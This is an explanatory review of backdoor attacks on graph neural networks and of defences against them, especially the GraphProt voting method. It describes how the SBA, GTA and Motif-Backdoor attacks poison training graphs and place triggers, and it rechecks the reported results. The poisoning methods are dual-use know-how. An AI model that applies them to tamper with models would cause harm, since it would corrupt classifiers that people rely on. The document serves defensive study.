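# Defending graph neural networks that already contain a backdoor: black-box shielding and decision-boundary inspection

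## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network, and what can a defender of a finished model see?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, usually with a list of numbers, called features, for each node. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are the nodes, the bonds are the edges, and each atom's features record its element. People use GNNs to screen molecules and to flag fraudulent Bitcoin transactions, fake accounts on social networks and malware, so some people would gain a lot if they could make a GNN give a wrong answer whenever they chose.

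A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The finished model classifies ordinary inputs about as well as it should, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, 2020) and Xi, Pang and colleagues (*Graph Backdoor*, 2020) each presented what they called the first backdoor attack on GNNs.

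The victim may have followed normal practice in the field. Training is expensive and labelled graphs are scarce. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) points out that model owners therefore hand training to cloud companies, download pre-trained models from public repositories, or gather data from the internet. Each of these practices lets someone else influence the training.

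### Message passing

A GNN computes by message passing: it repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues write one round as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\big(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers for node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\phi$ is a combining rule such as the mean. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function.

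For example, a molecule might be a chain of three atoms, carbon, carbon, oxygen, with a single feature per atom that is 1 for oxygen and 0 for anything else. If we ignore $W$ and $\sigma$ and let $\phi$ be the plain average of a node's own value and its neighbours' values, the chain goes from 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1/3, 1/2 after one round and 1/6, 5/18, 5/12 after two. The first carbon has no bond to the oxygen, but its value now depends on the oxygen's. In general, $K$ rounds carry information $K$ steps along the edges, so a few altered edges can shift the values of every nearby node.

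In graph classification, a readout step then pools all the node values into one vector for the whole graph, and a classifier uses that vector to assign the graph a class, such as "toxic" or "benign". In node classification, the model skips pooling and assigns a class to each node, typically within one large graph. Bitcoin data has been used for both tasks. Zhang and colleagues turned 658 transactions into 658 small graphs, each containing a transaction and its immediate money flows, while Xi and colleagues classified the nodes of a single network of 5,664 transactions.

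### How poisoned examples plant the trigger

*Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the attack with a drug-screening model. Suppose an attacker wants a poisonous compound to pass as benign. The attacker takes a small share of the training molecules, rewires three atoms in each so that they form a triangle, and changes the label to "benign". Because the triangle predicts "benign" in every altered molecule, learning this shortcut lowers the training error, and the model learns it along with the real chemistry. Later the attacker puts the same triangle into a poisonous molecule so that the model will classify it as benign.

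Stated more formally, the attacker wants a model $f$ with

$$f(G \oplus g) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad f(G) = y$$

for a graph $G$ of true class $y$, where $G \oplus g$ is the graph with trigger $g$ inserted and $y_t$ is the target class. The second condition keeps the attack hidden, since a buyer who tests the model on clean molecules will see nothing odd. Most attacks change labels as in this example. There are also clean-label attacks, which alter only training examples that already belong to the target class, so that every label still looks right.

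### Three attacks on graph classifiers

Zhang and colleagues used a random subgraph as the trigger, and later authors call their attack SBA (subgraph-based backdoor attack). To insert a trigger of $t$ nodes, the attacker picks $t$ nodes of the graph at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. This adds no nodes to the graph. The trigger's density is the fraction of its node pairs joined by an edge, $\rho = 2e/(t(t-1))$ for $e$ edges. By default, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs, set $\rho$ to 0.8, and set $t$ to 20% of the average graph size, which is three nodes on their Bitcoin data and 13 on Twitter, where each graph is a user with followers and followees.

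They avoided using a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes is joined, because a defender could search for one. Their preferred method joins each pair independently with probability $\rho$. Methods that imitate natural networks did worse, probably because the model has more trouble telling such a trigger from the ordinary parts of a graph. When they drew a new random trigger for every graph, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time on the Twitter dataset, compared with 82% for one fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers are similar enough in structure for the model to treat them alike. If so, blacklisting one exact subgraph would not help a defender much.

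Xi and colleagues' attack, GTA (graph trojaning attack), builds a different trigger for each input, including node features as well as edges. Their attacker starts from a pre-trained GNN and edits its weights, without knowing what classifier the eventual user will put on top. The attack therefore works on embeddings, the vectors that the GNN produces for whole graphs, and it balances two losses:

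$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(f_\theta(m(G; g_t)),\, f_\theta(G')\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(f_\theta(G),\, f_{\theta_0}(G)\big)$$

In $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, $G$ comes from the other classes, $G'$ comes from the target class, $m$ inserts the trigger $g_t$, and $\Delta$ measures distance. Lowering this loss moves triggered graphs towards the target class. Lowering $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ keeps the edited model $f_\theta$ close to the original $f_{\theta_0}$ on clean graphs of all classes. The attacker alternates between lowering the two losses.

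GTA generates the trigger with a small neural network, which takes a patch of the input graph and outputs which of its nodes to connect and what their new features should be. To keep the change small, GTA then searches for the patch most similar to the trigger. With access to 1% of the user's data, GTA made the model assign 98.0% of triggered graphs in AIDS, a set of 2,000 small molecules, to the target class, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Using the same complete subgraph with optimised features for every input had a success rate of 89.4%.

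Motif-Backdoor, from Zheng and colleagues, needs no trigger generator. It counts all motifs with three or four nodes, where motifs are small subgraphs that recur in a kind of network. It then chooses a trigger, giving priority first to a motif that the dataset lacks, then to one that is more common in the target class than elsewhere, and then to one with more edges. Counting motifs in 5% of the data gives roughly the same results as counting them in all of it.

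To decide where to place the trigger, the attacker shortlists the nodes with the most edges. The attacker then trains a stand-in model on the target model's confidence scores, uses it to find which of these nodes change the output most when deleted, and places the trigger there. As with SBA, the trigger used later does not have to match the planted one exactly. On the AIDS dataset, a model poisoned with a triangle responded about as often to another motif containing a closed loop (84.6% against 84.1%).

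Zheng and colleagues ran all three attacks under the same limits, with triggers of at most four nodes and 10% of the training graphs poisoned. These are the shares of attacked graphs that went to the target class on a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN design:

| Dataset | Random subgraph (SBA) | GTA | Motif-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 51.5% | 73.2% | 88.6% |
| AIDS | 49.4% | 93.2% | 96.9% |
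| NCI1 (molecules) | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| DBLP_v1 (publications) | 14.3% | 38.0% | 64.6% |

This table comes from the researchers who invented the winning attack. The four-node limit on triggers hurts SBA, which used larger ones on two of the three datasets in its own paper. The weak results on DBLP_v1 are hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to the dataset's size, with clean graphs far outnumbering poisoned ones, but they poisoned the same share of every dataset.

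In an attack on a node classifier, the attacker attaches a trigger subgraph to a chosen node in one large graph, and the model assigns that node to the target class. In the node-level version of GTA, a model with $K$ rounds of message passing assigns every unlabelled node within $K$ steps of the trigger to the target class. Clean and poisoned nodes are neighbours in this setting and exchange messages. In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues regard this as the harder case for a defender.

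### Two measures, and why zero is the wrong baseline

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Testers take $m$ graphs whose true class is something else, insert the trigger to get $\tilde G_1, \dots, \tilde G_m$, and compute

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde G_i) = y_t\big], \qquad \text{accuracy drop} = \text{Acc}(f_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(f)$$

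where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both accuracies refer to clean test graphs, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is a model with neither backdoor nor defence. The model $f$ can be the backdoored model alone or the same model with a defence around it. (The ASR formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper divides by the size of the clean test set. Their definition in words implies $m$.)

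A model with no backdoor at all can score well above zero on ASR. Zhang and colleagues measured this directly:

| ASR | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger inserted | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, trigger inserted | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The top row shows ordinary error. Bitcoin and Twitter have two classes each, so any non-target graph the model misclassifies is assigned to the target class. COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks, has three classes, but the target class has the most training graphs, and the model's mistakes tend to fall in that class. Inserting a trigger also damages the graph, which causes more mistakes. On Bitcoin, removing the backdoor perfectly would therefore leave the ASR near 51%, and the backdoor accounts for only 27 percentage points.

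A trigger can also work by carrying real evidence for the target class. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed every trigger from a node classifier's training data, trained the classifier on the rest, and then attacked it with triggers that imitate the usual neighbours of target-class nodes. The attack success rate (ASR) was 34.72% on the citation network Cora, where guessing among seven classes would give 14.29%. On the larger OGB-arxiv it was 5.4%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Erasing a planted association does not stop this part of the attack, which works even when the training data contains no triggers.

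### What the defender may hold

A drug company that has acquired a screening model may only be able to send in molecules and read "toxic" or "benign". These outputs are called hard labels. Some services also return scores, such as 0.97 for "benign", which are more informative because they change before the label does. Both are black-box access. If the company has downloaded the model file, it also has the weights, so it can compute gradients, inspect the embeddings and change the model.

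Whether or not the company can see the weights, it may have clean graphs, such as a few dozen compounds it tested in its own laboratory. Whoever trained the model usually keeps the training data, including the poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues sort defenders into white-box, grey-box and black-box. Their white-box defender knows both the training process and the parameters, so someone with a downloaded model file but no training data counts as grey-box, as do people in quite different positions. For a finished model, it is more useful to list what the defender has.

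Much of the recent work on graph backdoors needs the training data, which the defender of a finished model doesn't have. RIGBD, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, trains a model on the poisoned graph, drops edges at random and flags the training nodes whose predictions change most. It then trains a new model with a penalty for assigning those nodes to the target class. DShield compares a model that ignores the labels with one that uses them, discards the training nodes that look suspicious and trains again. For graph classifiers, *MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024) learns masks that cut suspect edges during training. PRAETORIAN, presented in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), lowers the average ASR on node classifiers to 0.55%, but also needs the poisoned graph.

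All of these methods start from the poisoned data and train a new model. Someone who receives only the finished model can't search the training data for poisoned examples or change how the model was trained. Lin and colleagues argue that the training-time setting is more practical, because collecting clean data to purify an existing model takes so much work. That is fair for an organisation that trains its own models, but training-time defences don't help one that bought or downloaded them.

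### Shielding, filtering, scanning, repair

Shielding changes how the defender queries the model but leaves the model itself unchanged. The defender submits several pieces or thinned-out copies of a graph and combines the answers, hoping that most of them lack a working trigger. In a simple version from *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024), the defender divides the graph into $T$ subgraphs, has the backdoored model classify each one, and returns the most frequent class. This vote needs only hard labels, and GraphProt, a shielding method for graph classifiers, needs only black-box access.

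Voting over randomly thinned graphs works poorly with an ordinary model because it was not trained on such graphs. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense on the Twitter dataset. With a backdoored model trained in the usual way, the vote had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% and a clean accuracy of 43%. With one trained on thinned graphs, the figures were 35% and 69%. A defender who receives a finished model cannot choose how it was trained.

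Filtering means checking each input as it arrives and holding back those that seem to carry a trigger. A filter can fail by letting a trigger through or by rejecting a clean molecule that the user needed classified. GTA's triggers are harder to filter because they differ from graph to graph and share no pattern to look for.

Scanning checks the model itself for a backdoor before anyone relies on it, without needing a triggered input. One approach searches for a small change that makes the model assign many inputs to the same class. Xi and colleagues, who tried such a scanner on GTA, note that the search is harder on graphs because they are discrete, and that the change needed may vary with the input. Much of the work on scanning was done on image models, and Lin and colleagues warn that image defences in general transfer poorly to graphs, where an attacker can rewire edges without changing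 any features.

Repair changes the model's weights to disable the trigger while preserving accuracy on clean graphs. It requires access to the weights and usually some clean graphs, but graph datasets are small. AIDS has 2,000 graphs and the protein dataset ENZYMES has 600, while the image dataset CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. A defender with 50 clean graphs would struggle even to check the result, since a three-point drop in accuracy would be a difference of only one or two graphs.

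## How can a graph model be shielded without looking inside it?

A business that rents a graph classifier from another company has only black-box access to it, and some of the business's users may know the trigger. *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024), the preprint that first described GraphProt, aims to protect such a business. The model's owner won't share parameters, partly because customers could use them to copy the model, and may also forbid fine-tuning (further training of the finished model). In *GraphProt* (2025), Yang, Lai and colleagues therefore allow the defender only the submitted graph and a handful of queries. The method needs no clean graphs.

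GraphProt, like any defense that votes over pieces of a graph, relies on the trigger being small enough that most pieces contain too little of it to activate the backdoor.

### Filter, sample, vote

GraphProt starts by removing suspicious nodes, without querying the model. It splits the graph's nodes into two groups twice, once using only the edges and once using only the features. The first split uses spectral clustering, which groups nodes that have many edges among themselves and few to the rest. The second uses a Gaussian mixture, which fits two bell-shaped distributions to the nodes' feature vectors and assigns each node to the likelier one. GraphProt treats the smaller group in each split as suspicious and removes the nodes that are in both smaller groups, along with their edges. For example, if the smaller groups are nodes 1 to 6 and nodes 4 to 9, it removes nodes 4, 5 and 6.

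This filter is crude. Splitting a clean graph in two also produces a smaller group, so clean graphs can lose nodes. If a trigger rewires edges but leaves the features unchanged, the Gaussian mixture has little to detect. Yang, Lai and colleagues don't expect the filter to catch the whole trigger, and they rely on the vote to handle the rest.

GraphProt then draws $K$ subgraphs from the $n'$ nodes that remain, with $K = 5$ by default. A subgraph consists of the chosen nodes and whatever edges run between them. There are three variants:

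- GraphProt-R picks a fraction $p$ of the nodes at random, with $p = 0.2$ by default.
- GraphProt-T uses spectral clustering to divide the nodes into $\lfloor n'/K \rfloor$ clusters, and picks one node at random from each.
- GraphProt-TF picks nodes as T does, then keeps a random fraction $r$ of the feature columns in each subgraph and sets the others to zero. The default is $r = 0.8$.

The model $f$ classifies each subgraph $G_k$, and the defender returns the class with the most votes:

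$$g(G) = \arg\max_{y} N_y, \qquad N_y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G_k) = y\big]$$

If two classes tie, the one with the lower index wins. Five votes can't tie when there are only two classes, but with three or more they can split 2–2–1. An attacker whose target class has the lowest index would win every tie involving that class, so a random tie-break might be safer.

In the R variant, the defender can change the number of votes without changing the size of the subgraphs, but in T and TF, $K$ sets both. At $K = 1$, each cluster is a single node and the subgraph is the whole filtered graph. At high $K$, the formula can give a size of zero. Yang, Lai and colleagues tried values up to 22 on the AIDS molecules, which average 15.69 nodes, and $\lfloor 15/22 \rfloor$ is zero. Their code presumably sets a minimum size.

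The feature mask in TF matters only when there are several feature columns. With ten columns, it keeps eight, so a trigger that depends on one column loses it in 20% of the subgraphs, and a trigger that needs three columns loses at least one in 53%. If the only feature is a single number, such as the node's degree (its number of edges), the mask always keeps it because GraphProt rounds the number of kept columns up, so TF is the same as T.

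### A worked example with sixteen nodes

Consider a molecule of 16 atoms, about the AIDS average, in which five atoms belong to the trigger. Yang, Lai and colleagues used triggers of this size in their main tests. Suppose that the filter removes nothing and that GraphProt-R draws three different atoms for each subgraph, since $\lfloor 0.2 \times 16 \rfloor = 3$. There are 560 ways to choose three atoms from 16:

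| Trigger atoms in the subgraph | Number of choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 29.5% |
| 1 | 275 | 49.1% |
| 2 | 110 | 19.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.8% |

About 29% of subgraphs contain none of the trigger's atoms, and 79% contain at most one. No subgraph can contain the whole trigger, because the trigger has five atoms and each subgraph has three.

Now suppose that the model gives the true class whenever the backdoor stays silent and the target class whenever it fires. If $q$ is the chance that it stays silent on one subgraph, the five-vote majority is right with probability

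$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

For the same graph, trigger and defence, the vote's accuracy depends on whether one trigger atom is enough to fire the backdoor. If it takes two, $q$ is 0.79 and the vote is right about 93% of the time. If one is enough, $q$ is 0.29 and the vote is right about 16% of the time.

More votes won't fix this. With 15 subgraphs of the same size, the 93% rises to 99%, but the 16% falls to 5%. A larger vote makes the more common answer more likely to win, and in the second case that answer is the attacker's.

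Smaller subgraphs do help against the trigger:

| Atoms per subgraph | Vote is right if one trigger atom is harmless | Vote is right if one trigger atom fires the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 42% |
| 3 | 93% | 16% |
| 5 | 47% | 1% |
| 8 | 2% | under 0.1% |

The drawback is that the model has less information. If the 16 atoms form a simple chain, three atoms drawn at random have no bonds between them 65% of the time, and the model then has to classify three unconnected atoms. The 93% figure assumes that the model always classifies the sampled atoms correctly when the backdoor isn't triggered. If it is right only 80% of the time in those cases, and there are two classes, the figure falls to 73%.

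Even a partial filter would help a lot. Suppose it removes three of the five trigger atoms and nothing else. Thirteen atoms remain, and GraphProt draws two of them for each subgraph, so 71% of subgraphs contain no trigger atom. Even if one trigger atom is enough to activate the backdoor, the vote is right about 84% of the time, compared with 16% without the filter.

Topology sampling changes the odds differently because spectral clustering tends to group densely connected nodes, and many triggers are dense. If the five trigger atoms make up one of the three clusters, GraphProt-T draws exactly one of them for every subgraph. The vote then succeeds exactly when one trigger atom is not enough to activate the backdoor. Real clusters will match the trigger less exactly, but spreading the sample across the graph still works only to the extent that isolated pieces of the trigger have no effect.

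### Does a piece of the trigger set off the backdoor?

Yang, Lai and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor stays dormant if a subgraph has none of the trigger or "only a trivial fragment" of it. They don't define how large a trivial fragment can be. In the example, 51% of subgraphs contain no trigger atoms when the trigger has three atoms, but only 39% do when it has four. Clean subgraphs are then no longer a majority, so the method needs the assumption about trivial fragments for any trigger of four or more atoms.

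The same limit applies to larger graphs. When GraphProt-R samples a fraction $p$ of the nodes, the share of subgraphs that contain none of a trigger's $t$ nodes is roughly $(1-p)^t$. At $p = 0.2$ this is 33% for five nodes and 5% for 13 nodes, the default trigger size that Zhang and colleagues used on their Twitter graphs. On a Twitter graph of average size, only 23% of subgraphs would contain at most one of those 13 nodes, so for the defense to work, trigger fragments of two or more nodes would have to be harmless too.

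Whether a fragment is harmless probably depends on what the trigger consists of. If the trigger is only a pattern of edges, a single trigger node contains none of it, because every planted edge runs between two trigger nodes. Two trigger nodes share at most one edge, which is hardly distinctive. The 93% looks reasonable, even pessimistic, for such a trigger. But GTA also changes node features, which a node keeps in the subgraph, so a single GTA node could be enough to activate the backdoor.

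Features can also reveal a pattern of edges. Many graph datasets use a node's degree as its feature, and a node in a dense trigger has an unusually high degree. Zhang and colleagues' earlier voting defence recalculated such features after thinning the graph, but GraphProt's formula copies them unchanged. If a defender computes degrees on the whole graph and applies this formula literally, a trigger node's feature still shows a high degree even after the node loses all its edges. Recalculating the degrees is easy and seems clearly better here.

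Since backdoored models can respond to triggers that resemble the planted one, they might also respond to part of it. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* comes closer to testing this. In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Four malicious parties each planted their own small triggers, and the researchers compared these with a combined trigger. The combined trigger succeeded more often, although nobody had used it in training. This suggests that the response grows with the amount of trigger present, which would help a defense based on voting. However, the attackers had trained the model on the pieces, which would make voting less effective. The researchers also did not cut a trigger into fragments and measure how often each one activated the backdoor, which is what a defender would want to know.

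The model must still correctly classify subgraphs that don't trigger the backdoor. Yang, Lai and colleagues assume that each subgraph keeps enough feature information for this. That assumption failed in Zhang and colleagues' vote over thinned Twitter graphs, where even a clean model was only 48% accurate without training on such graphs, compared with 71% with it. GraphProt's models had no such training either, yet Yang, Lai and colleagues report losing only about five points of clean accuracy on average. Their datasets are mostly molecules and proteins, and a few atoms with informative features may be easier to classify than a social network with most of its edges missing.

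A defender can limit how many votes the trigger can affect, rather than rely on harmless fragments. GraphProt-R draws each subgraph separately, so the same trigger node can appear in all five. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* instead divides the graph with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a number. The hash of a node's identifier determines which of $T$ subgraphs receives the node's features, and the hash of a pair of identifiers determines which receives the edge between those nodes. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes but has zeros in place of features assigned to other subgraphs.

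A trigger that alters four edges and the features of three nodes can then affect at most seven votes, even if every fragment of the trigger activates the backdoor. The rule must ignore the graph's structure and features, since otherwise an attacker could work out how to get the trigger into more subgraphs. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general principle that a bounded change to the graph affects a bounded number of votes, so the winning class stays the same if its lead is large enough. The drawback is that each subgraph has only about $1/T$ of the edges. Yang, Lai and colleagues instead give a probabilistic proof for GraphProt-R, but it doesn't cover GraphProt-T or GraphProt-TF.

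### An earlier "black-box" method that changes the model

*Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with GraphProt, presents an earlier two-phase defense called BloGBaD. In the first phase, BloGBaD uses a Gaussian mixture to find poisoned nodes in the test graphs, then removes their trigger features by clustering and filtering. This resembles the feature half of GraphProt's filter. In the second phase, it fine-tunes the model with a loss that includes a penalty for the poisoned features, so that the model stops responding to them.

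In the abstract, Yang, Li and colleagues claim that BloGBaD works without the training data or information about the parameters. The claim about training data is plausible, since the filter works on test graphs. The claim about parameters is hard to reconcile with the second phase, fine-tuning, which requires someone to be able to update the weights. In the GraphProt paper, Yang, Lai and colleagues also describe BloGBaD differently, listing it among defences that fine-tune using extra clean samples or model parameters. They write that it uses details of the model's structure.

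On the most charitable reading, BloGBaD's user never has to inspect the weights. BloGBaD might therefore run on a commercial service that lets customers submit data for fine-tuning but keeps the weights private. On a service that only answers queries, a defender could use only its filter. By the definitions used here, the filter is black-box, but the second phase, which fine-tunes the model, is repair. GraphProt replaces the fine-tuning with a vote.

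### Why single nodes are harder

Voting suits graph classification because the label applies to the whole graph. Several parts of a toxic molecule may each suggest that it is toxic. The defender can discard any one part, including the part with the trigger, and still query the model on the rest.

GraphProt's sampling makes little sense for node classification, where the trigger is attached to the node that the model has to label. A random fifth of a citation network would omit that node four times out of five, and a subgraph without the node can't produce a vote on its label. The defender would have to keep the node in every sample, draw the rest from the nodes around it, and count only the labels that the model gives to that node.

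The defender then has to remove the trigger without removing too much of the rest of the graph. Suppose a node has four genuine neighbours and the trigger is attached to it by one extra edge. If the defender makes five copies of the graph, drops each edge with probability 0.5 and takes a majority vote, there is a 50% chance that most of the copies still contain the trigger. Dropping edges with probability 0.8 leaves most of the copies free of the trigger 94% of the time, but the node then keeps only 0.8 genuine neighbours per copy on average. A GNN classifies a node largely from its neighbours, so accuracy would probably suffer, especially if the model never saw such sparse graphs in training.

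Dropping edges also doesn't remove a trigger in the node's own features, because every copy includes the node. According to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), RIGBD, which also relies on random edge dropping, does well against many subgraph triggers but becomes less reliable when the attacker puts the trigger in node features and leaves the edges mostly intact. A voting defence for nodes would need to mask features too, and much more heavily than GraphProt-TF does. At TF's default setting, a trigger in a single feature column would survive in about 80% of the copies, so in a five-copy vote, at least three copies would be free of the trigger only about 6% of the time.

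## How well has black-box shielding worked in tests?

Yang, Lai and colleagues tested GraphProt on 30 combinations of attack, model and dataset, all for graph classification. The GraphProt-T variant reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 89% to 15%, with accuracy on clean graphs 3.3 percentage points below that of a clean, undefended model. Clean models still assign 13% of the triggered graphs to the target class, so 15% is close to the best one could expect. However, these results come from the method's developers.

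### The main comparison

The researchers ran GTA against GCN, GraphSAGE (which samples and pools each node's neighbours) and GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour). They ran SBA and Motif-Backdoor against GCN only. They used six datasets: three of molecules (AIDS, DHFR and NCI1), two of proteins (ENZYMES and PROTEINS) and COLLAB. They trained the backdoored model on two-thirds of each dataset and used the rest for testing. Every trigger in the main comparison had five nodes, and GraphProt ran at its default settings.

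They compared GraphProt with three other defences:

- GNNSecurer, which Downer, Wang and Wang presented in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), uses explanations of a model's predictions to find poisoned graphs.
- Fine-pruning deletes some of the model's parameters and then trains it further.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the graph many times and combines the model's answers.

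Here are some of the results for GCN. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy drop in points:

| | AIDS, GTA | COLLAB, GTA | AIDS, SBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 99.8%, 0.7 | 94.4%, 1.9 | 59.2%, 3.0 |
| Clean model | 16.5%, 0 | 10.3%, 0 | 7.4%, 0 |
| GNNSecurer | 21.2%, 8.3 | 16.5%, 4.9 | 19.5%, 7.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 35.9%, 9.7 | 27.2%, 9.0 | 44.6%, 16.3 |
| Randomised smoothing | 40.5%, 1.7 | 31.2%, 1.3 | 22.9%, 1.0 |
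| GraphProt-R | 19.5%, 4.1 | 16.2%, 3.4 | 17.6%, 6.3 |
| GraphProt-T | 14.2%, 1.9 | 17.4%, 5.1 | 10.0%, 3.8 |
| GraphProt-TF | 5.8%, 4.9 | 19.1%, 7.9 | 18.9%, 5.5 |

The 5.8% for GraphProt-TF on AIDS is well below the clean model's 16.5%. Yang, Lai and colleagues point out that GTA's triggers work partly as ordinary adversarial inputs, so they fool some models that never learned them. Cutting the graph into pieces can break that effect too. A clean model with GraphProt would therefore be a better baseline than a clean model alone, but the comparison doesn't include one.

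That missing baseline matters more for the other two attacks. Clean models have an average ASR of 6.1% under SBA and 8.2% under Motif-Backdoor, while GraphProt-T leaves 11.9% and 15.0%. The difference of six or seven points could come from backdoors that still fire or from ordinary mistakes on small subgraphs.

### The averages in the paper don't match its tables

Yang, Lai and colleagues rank the defences by average ASR and average accuracy drop, but many of the averages in their text differ from what their own tables give. The recomputed figures below cover all 18 GTA results and all 12 results for SBA and Motif-Backdoor:

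| | GTA, as stated | GTA, recomputed | SBA and Motif, as stated | SBA and Motif, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphProt, all variants | 19.7%, 5.3 | 18.2%, 4.5 | 17.2%, 4.5 | 17.5%, 4.5 |
| GraphProt-R | – | 21.4%, 3.8 | – | 20.5%, 4.2 |
| GraphProt-T | – | 16.1%, 3.5 | – | 13.5%, 3.1 |
| GraphProt-TF | – | 16.9%, 6.4 | – | 18.4%, 6.1 |
| GNNSecurer | 20.9%, 9.7 | 21.2%, 5.9 | 24.3%, 8.3 | 21.1%, 7.0 |
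| Fine-pruning | 34.1%, 8.0 | 30.1%, 10.0 | 39.7%, 11.9 | 39.7%, 11.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | 37.9%, 1.3 | 39.8%, 1.0 | 26.1%, 1.3 | 28.6%, 1.1 |
| Clean model | – | 16.2%, 0 | – | 7.2%, 0 |

The ranking by ASR stays the same, with GraphProt first on average and GNNSecurer second. The ranking by accuracy changes for GTA because GNNSecurer loses 5.9 points rather than 9.7, which puts it ahead of fine-pruning and slightly ahead of GraphProt-TF.

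The averages stated for SBA and Motif-Backdoor are for SBA alone, except for GraphProt's accuracy drop. This makes GraphProt's advantage over GNNSecurer look too large, because GNNSecurer does much better against Motif-Backdoor than against SBA. Against Motif-Backdoor, GNNSecurer's ASR is 18.0%, and the average for the three GraphProt variants is 17.8%.

A defender has to choose one variant, so the average over all three isn't much use in practice. GraphProt-R is level with GNNSecurer on ASR but keeps more accuracy. GraphProt-T seems the best default because it has a lower ASR than GNNSecurer in 23 of the 30 combinations and, on average, loses the least accuracy of the three variants.

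GraphProt-TF is harder to recommend. It has a lower ASR than GraphProt-T in only eight combinations, six of which are on AIDS or ENZYMES under GTA or Motif-Backdoor with a GCN or GAT model. Under SBA, which changes edges but not the original features, adding the feature mask to GraphProt-T raises the average ASR from 11.9% to 18.8%. The mask has little to remove under this attack, and it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

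None of these figures has an error range. A third of ENZYMES is 200 graphs, and an ASR of 20% measured on 200 graphs has a standard error of almost three points, so a gap of a point or two in a single cell means very little. The earlier preprint, *Defense-as-a-Service*, has different values for several GraphProt results, although most of its ASRs for the other defences are the same.

### Votes, trigger size and sampling rate

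Yang, Lai and colleagues varied GraphProt's settings only on a GCN trained on the AIDS dataset. They used the GTA attack in all of these tests except the one on trigger patterns.

In one GraphProt experiment, the number of subgraphs, $K$, was raised from 1 to 22. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 19% for GraphProt-R, 14% for GraphProt-T and 6% for GraphProt-TF, while clean accuracy rose and levelled off at between 86% and 90%. These ASRs are almost the same as in the main comparison, where $K$ was 5, so votes beyond the fifth seem to add little. GraphProt-R's subgraphs stay the same size as $K$ grows, so extra votes only reduce the effect of chance in the sampling. If its ASR stays at 19%, then the model assigns most subgraphs to the target class for roughly a fifth of the triggered graphs. A clean model might also misclassify many of these graphs.

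Trigger size matters much more. The researchers tested triggers of one to ten nodes. The ASR rose with trigger size for all three variants, most sharply at about eight nodes, which is half the size of an average AIDS graph. GraphProt-TF was the most robust. Clean accuracy changed by less than three points throughout.

The 16-atom example from the previous section predicts a failure at about this size. Suppose again that GraphProt-R draws three atoms for each subgraph, that one trigger atom is harmless and that two fire the backdoor:

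| Trigger atoms | Subgraphs with at most one | Five-vote majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 93% |
| 6 | 70% | 83% |
| 7 | 60% | 68% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 40% | 32% |

If a single trigger atom were enough, the vote would already fail at five atoms, but GraphProt-R's measured attack success rate there is only 19.5%. This looks like evidence that small fragments of a GTA trigger are mostly harmless, even though GTA changes node features as well as edges.

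Another possible explanation is the filter, which removes nodes from the smaller group. It may catch much of the trigger while the trigger is a minority of the graph, but once the trigger makes up more than half, the filter may start deleting genuine atoms instead. Both explanations predict trouble at about eight atoms. Running GraphProt without its filter would distinguish between them, but the published ablations don't include that test. They do show that the filter isn't the only part of the defense that lowers ASR, because GraphProt-T classifies the whole filtered graph at $K=1$, and its ASR falls as $K$ rises.

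The threat from an eight-node trigger depends on the data. An attacker who changes eight atoms of a 16-atom molecule has rewritten half of it and no longer has the compound they wanted to get past the model. An attacker who controls many fake accounts in a social network might be able to use a trigger that large.

The trigger's pattern made little difference. Yang, Lai and colleagues tried four kinds of five-node SBA trigger: a random graph, a small-world graph (tight clusters with a few shortcuts), a preferential-attachment graph (a few nodes have most of the edges) and a complete graph. GraphProt-R did somewhat worse on the preferential-attachment trigger, and GraphProt-T had the lowest ASR overall.

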